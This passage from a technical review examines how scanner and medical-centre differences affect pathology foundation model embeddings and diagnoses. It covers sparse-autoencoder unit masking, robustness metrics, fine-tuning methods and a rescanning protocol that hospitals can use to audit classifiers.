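The first check, a scanner probe before and after removal, is missing too. Witte and colleagues evaluated their scanner classifier by AUROC but don't report the value in the paper's text or tables. They also don't report a new scanner probe on the masked units, so the amount of remaining scanner information is unknown.

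### What the masked units respond to

Witte and colleagues looked at the tissue spots that most strongly activate the units with the largest scanner weights. On both scanners, these units often responded to similar or identical tissue, although some also responded to the background. A unit that responded only to the scanner would not be expected to favor particular tissue. It is more likely that most of these units respond to some tissue structure, and do so more strongly on one scanner.

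Suppose a gland unit averages 1.0 on the Aperio and 1.3 on the 3DHistech for the same tissue. Masking the unit removes this difference but also the information about glands. If the scanner multiplies every activation by the same factor, dividing the 3DHistech activations by 1.3 would remove the difference and keep that information. Calling such a unit "domain-specific", as the paper does, is therefore misleading. A large probe weight also doesn't prove that the unit shifts between scanners, since a probe can use one unit to cancel tissue variation in another.

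Some evidence suggests that the relapse classifier relies mostly on units other than those that encode the scanner. Witte and colleagues drew a map that places units close together if their activations change in similar ways between the two scans. Units with large relapse weights were mainly in areas where scanner weights were small. The separation is partial and comes from a two-dimensional projection, but it is consistent with the small effect of masking.

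The first column of the table gives the study's most direct evidence on harm. The relapse classifier was trained only on Aperio images, using the original embedding with nothing removed. Its AUROC was 68.2 on Aperio images and 68.6 on 3DHistech images, so changing the scanner did not lower it.

However, predictions can change even when the AUROC doesn't. Suppose scanner B adds 0.5 to the predicted log-odds of relapse for every patient. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC on scanner B alone is unchanged. But a patient with a predicted risk of 40% on scanner A would have a predicted risk of 52% on scanner B, which would cross a treatment threshold of 50%.

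### Named units and the rest of the code

Researchers often probe only the few units they can name, but the diagnostic classifier usually uses all the units. Suppose a classifier's score is the activation of a plasma-cell unit plus half the activation of an unnamed unit. If scanner B does not change the plasma-cell unit but raises the unnamed unit's activation by 0.8, the score rises by 0.4. A scanner probe on the plasma-cell unit would perform at chance and miss this shift.

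The prostate cancer study by Zafeiriou and colleagues shows how much a classifier can depend on each part of the code. Pathologists assign areas of prostate cancer to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5 based on gland architecture, and combine the patterns in a biopsy into a Grade Group from 1 to 5. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained a grading network on all 2,048 units of an SAE, 69 of which have names. To test whether the network uses the named units for a pattern, they set those units to zero and counted how many small areas it still assigned to that pattern.

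As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed units, matched to the named set in size and in how often the units fire. The table gives the results on 100 test slides.

| Gleason pattern | Named units removed | Change after named removal | Range after random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

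On the full test set of 506 slides, the named removals cut the predictions by 97.6%, 48.7% and 89.9%. In each row of the table, the named removal had a larger effect than all 20 random removals. With only 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, but the gaps are wide enough that more random sets would probably not change the conclusion.

The random sets match the named ones in how often their units fire, but not necessarily in how strongly. The 69 named units make up 3.4% of the code but account for a median of 42% of the activation in tumour areas of these slides. Removing a random set may therefore take away less of the network's input, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the named units differ from other units.

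Removing units for one pattern also changed how often the network predicted others. Without the units for well-formed glands, which belong to pattern 3, the network assigned 52% more areas to pattern 4 and 19% more to pattern 5. A changed prediction after removal therefore shows that the network depended on the units, but not that they affect only one pattern.

About half of the pattern 4 predictions stayed the same after all 34 named units for that pattern were removed, which is the most important result for a scanner audit. Zafeiriou and colleagues attribute this to evidence in the unnamed units. Even if all 69 named units passed a scanner test, the scanner could still change these predictions through the other 1,979 units.

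SAE units may not capture all the information in an embedding. Kim and colleagues trained PICASSO, an SAE framework, on more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 types of cancer. With 30 active units per patch, it reconstructs just over 80% of the variance in the original embeddings. A classifier that uses the original embeddings also receives the remaining variance, which could include scanner information that a probe on all the SAE units would miss.

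Kim and colleagues also used removal to study a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. In more than 80% of 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled as tumour, turning off that image's five most influential units changed the label to normal. A few units can therefore determine a prediction, which is a reason to look at the influential units first.

They applied the same method to tissue folds, a type of artefact. They identified five units that respond to folds, set them to zero and used their image generator to confirm that the fold signal was gone from the embeddings. They report that suppressing artefact units makes a classifier rely less on artefacts. Folds are an easier target than scanners, because a fold affects only part of a slide and a pathologist can recognise it. A scanner affects every patch, and in EXPOSE it seems to act largely through units that also respond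 to tissue.

### Weighing biology against the medical centre

Several measures compare biology with technical differences in the whole embedding instead of in single units. The best known is the robustness index from PathoROB, a benchmark of pathology foundation models. It takes the k nearest neighbours of each patch in the embedding space and counts two kinds:

- SO neighbours have the same biological class as the patch but come from another medical centre.
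- OS neighbours have another biological class but come from the same centre.

The index is the share of SO neighbours among all neighbours of these two kinds:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

The robustness index (RI) ignores neighbours that match the patch in both biological class and centre, or in neither. With 300 SO neighbours (same class, other centre) and 700 OS neighbours (other class, same centre) over the whole dataset, RI is 0.30, so the centre shapes the embedding more than the biology does.

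*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) identifies weaknesses in this index. It counts neighbours but ignores how close they are, and it leaves out every patch that has neither kind among its k nearest neighbours. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph node patches, the index used only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model, so different models were scored on different patches.

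Their alternative, the robustness margin, gives every patch a score. For each patch, it finds the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and compares their average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If the SO neighbours are at an average distance of 0.20 and the OS neighbours at 0.30, the margin is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. A negative margin means the centre matters more than the biology for that patch.

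The table shows four of the 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested on Camelyon. The second column is the balanced accuracy of a probe that predicts the centre by a vote of the nearest neighbours.

| Model | Accuracy for the centre | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 13% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37% |
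| UNI | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Hibou-L | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99% |

The probe identifies the centre almost perfectly for all four models, but the robustness index ranges from 0.01 to 0.81. Reporting only that the centre is "decodable" would therefore leave out most of the difference between Virchow2 and Hibou-L. The exact accuracies are still informative, since the rank correlation between accuracy for the centre and the median margin was −0.94 over the 20 models. This is partly because both depend on which patches are near each other, and a linear probe's accuracy might not follow the margin so closely.

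The share of patches with poor margins matters as well as the median margin. The models CONCH and Virchow2 both have a median margin of 0.20, but 22.5% of CONCH's margins are zero or negative, compared with 12.9% of Virchow2's. If the patches with zero or negative margins came mostly from one kind of tumour, a classifier could fail on that kind while doing well on average.

A direction in the embedding that adds little to the distances between patches can still have a large weight in a classifier, so neither the index nor the margin can show what a particular classifier uses. The centre label also reflects differences between centres other than the scanner.

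Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts harm by training linear classifiers on datasets with an increasingly strong association between centre and class, then measuring how much accuracy the classifiers lost on test data without that association. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets when the test images came from the same centres as the training images, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new centres.

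Their test of four models that embed whole slides, on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, shows most clearly that decodability does not determine harm. The centre was almost perfectly decodable from all four models. In the association experiment, MOOZY lost only 6.5% of its above-chance performance and PRISM lost 7.8%, compared with 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. The margin did not fully explain these differences, since PRISM and MOOZY lost about the same amount even though PRISM's median margin was 0.26 and MOOZY's was slightly negative.

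### From the medical centre to slide-level predictions

A diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide, and combining thousands of patches could weaken or strengthen the centre's signature. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested six foundation models on skin, breast and lung cancer. For each of four datasets, they used slides from two centres and trained a classifier to separate two diagnoses. They varied the association between centre and diagnosis in the training set without changing the number of slides.

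The researchers measured the association between centre and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each centre supplies only one diagnosis. With equal group sizes, V = 0.5 means that one centre supplies 75% of the slides with the first diagnosis and 25% of those with the second. The test slides always had V = 0, so a classifier that had learned only the centre would score a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

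Balanced accuracy fell as V increased across models and datasets, so centre information affects slide-level predictions. On breast cancers from TCGA, CONCH and another model, KEEP, remained quite accurate even at high V, but accuracy fell substantially for most other combinations of model and dataset.

Carretero and colleagues summarise each combination by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. This score combines how accurate a classifier is overall with how much its accuracy falls as V rises, so a classifier that stays at 0.70 gets the same area as one that falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.50. KEEP's embeddings were among the least dominated by the centre, but with one of the two methods of combining patches, it had the lowest area of all six models on lymph node slides, 54.8%. KEEP may still have used the centre there, or it may be poor at finding small metastases, and either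 could explain the low area.

Applying the batch-effect correction ComBat to the embeddings lowered the area under the curve in 34 of 48 settings and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for CONCH on lymph nodes to a loss of 8.5 points for KEEP on breast cancer.

One likely reason is that ComBat can't separate the centre from the diagnosis when they nearly coincide. At V = 1, every difference between the centres in the training set is also a difference between the diagnoses, so a correction estimated from those slides can't remove one without the other. Removing decodable centre information can therefore do more harm than leaving it in.

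The experiment shows how classifiers respond to associations that the researchers created, some of them extreme. The effect on a hospital's classifier depends on the associations in its training data and on whether they also hold for its patients. If tumours are more common in images from scanner B both in training and in use, relying on the scanner can raise accuracy. This reliance becomes harmful when the hospital replaces a scanner or changes which patients it sends to each machine.

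### Fine-tuning on matched images

Another approach is to change the foundation model so that the scanner affects its embeddings less. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents SPECTRA, which uses the matched images in PLISM. In each training step, SPECTRA compares a patch from one combination of scanner and stain with 900 patches from another, one of which shows the same location in the tissue. The training pulls the two matching embeddings together and pushes the other 899 away. All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising either doesn't help to find the match.

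The robustness index rose for all seven models, by 0.05 to 0.37, with the largest gain for Phikon-v2 (0.47 to 0.84). The developers used this index to decide when to stop training, so these gains are probably inflated. On more independent benchmarks, the average AUROC over 38 slide-level tasks rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038, and predictions of gene expression improved slightly on average.

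The results were worse on a tissue classification dataset derived from TCGA, where scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of model and test, by an average of 5.0 points in those 20. The original models may have been using hospital signatures as shortcuts on this dataset, in which case the lower scores are a more accurate measure of performance. But fine-tuning may also have removed useful biology, and the results don't establish which happened. Because PLISM's stains are on neighbouring sections, SPECTRA may also learn to ignore some real differences between cells. The predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven models.

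*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports a similar improvement for ten models, with the average robustness index rising from 0.72 to 0.87. Its authors work at Waiv, a company that releases two of the fine-tuned models. According to the SPECTRA paper, the preprint did not describe the training method as of September 2026. The preprint's claim of "no observed trade-off" holds for most averages but not for every test. For example, UNI2-h's linear-probe classification score fell from 86.3 to 85.5.

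In one example from the Waiv study, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch centres grouped partly by centre before fine-tuning and mostly by the presence of cancer afterwards. The researchers grouped the embeddings without using any labels, then measured how well the groups matched the centres and the presence of cancer with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. After fine-tuning, the index fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for centre and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for cancer, although the fine-tuning had not used any of these centres.

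The original embeddings also suggest that the scanner accounts for an important part of the differences between centres. Three of the five centres used the same 3DHistech scanner model, and their patches formed a single cluster. The other two centres each used a different scanner, and the patches from each formed a separate cluster.

Even after such a change, the centre may still be decodable when its index is 0.01, because a supervised probe can use directions that grouping without labels ignores. Hou and Huang learn from rescanned slides how a scanner shifts embeddings, then use other regions of a slide to predict the shift for the region of interest. With two foundation models and five scanners, their method reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue by 16% to 39%, but predictions could still differ if the remaining distance lies in a direction with a large weight in the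 classifier.

Carloni and colleagues come closer to measuring whether a model uses scanner information, because they evaluate its final predictions. They add a contrastive loss while training a classifier that predicts mutations in the gene EGFR from lung cancer slides. The loss makes the classifier's representations more similar for scans of the same specimen from different scanners, and less similar for different specimens from the same scanner. They report that predictions generalised better between scanners and that EGFR accuracy stayed the same or improved. The result covers one gene in one type of cancer.

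### Rescanning the same tissue

The most direct way to find out whether a scanner changes a diagnosis is to scan the same slides on two machines and run the complete system on both sets of images. Patient differences can't affect this comparison, and it covers every way the scanner affects the prediction, including through units no one has named or probed.

Zafeiriou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 323 prostate biopsies scanned on three machines. They measured agreement between Grade Groups with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement with the grades from the Leica scans was 0.87 for the Grundium scans but only 0.74 for the Hamamatsu scans.

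The network also agreed less with the pathologists on the Hamamatsu scans. Its agreement with the two pathologists who graded nearly all the biopsies was 0.80 and 0.75 on the Leica scans, but 0.66 and 0.63 on the Hamamatsu. In one case, all three pathologists assigned Grade Group 5, and so did the network on the Leica and Grundium scans. On the Hamamatsu scan, the network detected no pattern 5 and assigned Grade Group 4.

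Routine checks of the SAE would not have revealed this problem. On the Hamamatsu scans, an average of 48.7 units were active at a time, close to the intended 48, and the reconstruction error was 0.25, compared with 0.26 on the Leica. A comparison network that uses the original embeddings instead of the SAE units was affected at least as much. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss arises before the SAE, in the foundation model or the image.

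A stable AUROC does not rule out such changes. The SPECTRA paper describes a study by Thiringer and colleagues (2026) that scanned the same slides on different devices. The AUROC stayed largely the same, but the predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner, as in the earlier example of a patient whose risk rose from 40% to 52%. The study also found that model size did not reliably predict robustness.

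A hospital could run its own test as follows:

1. Choose slides that represent its patients, including cases near the diagnostic cut-off.
2. Scan each slide twice on scanner A and once on scanner B, cleaning and reloading the slide each time.
3. Align the images, mark the tissue once and use the same outline on every scan.
4. Record the activation of each unit and the final prediction for every scan.
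5. Compare the changes between A and B with the changes between the two scans on A.

The repeat scan on scanner A is necessary because differences in focus and small shifts in position can also change a prediction. Suppose the diagnosis changes for 2 of 100 slides between the two scans on A, and for 9 of 100 between A and B. The change of scanner then plausibly accounts for only about 7 of those 9 changes. Without the repeat scan, the hospital would attribute all 9 to the scanner.

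Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so for each diagnosis the hospital should report the typical absolute change and the number of patients who cross the cut-off, as well as the average change.

For a linear classifier, each unit contributes its weight multiplied by its change in activation between scans, and these contributions add up exactly to the change in the score. In the following example, the classifier uses three units.

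| Unit | Weight | Change from A to B | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma-cell unit | 1.5 | +0.02 | +0.030 |
| First unnamed unit | 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.320 |
| Second unnamed unit | 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.315 |

The total change is 0.035, so the prediction hardly moves even though a probe could easily detect the scanner from either unnamed unit. This result depends on the classifier's weights. If retraining lowers the weight of the second unnamed unit to 0.2, the total change rises to 0.28, even with the same units and scanners. The hospital should therefore repeat the test after every retraining, but it can reuse the scans.

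A non-linear classifier has no such simple breakdown, so the researcher can take the activations from the scan on A, replace those of one group of units with the activations from B, and rerun the classifier. If replacing the unnamed units changes the diagnosis but replacing the plasma-cell units does not, the scanner affects the diagnosis through the unnamed units. No real image may produce this mix of activations, so the result is most convincing if the reverse replacement, from A into B, undoes the change.

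If none of 100 independent slides changes diagnosis, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit), or about 1% if none of 300 changes. The result applies only to those two scanners at their current settings, and it doesn't cover staining or cutting. To test a staining protocol, the laboratory would have to stain neighbouring sections in two ways. It would also have to include pairs with identical staining, to measure how much the predictions differ because the sections contain different cells.
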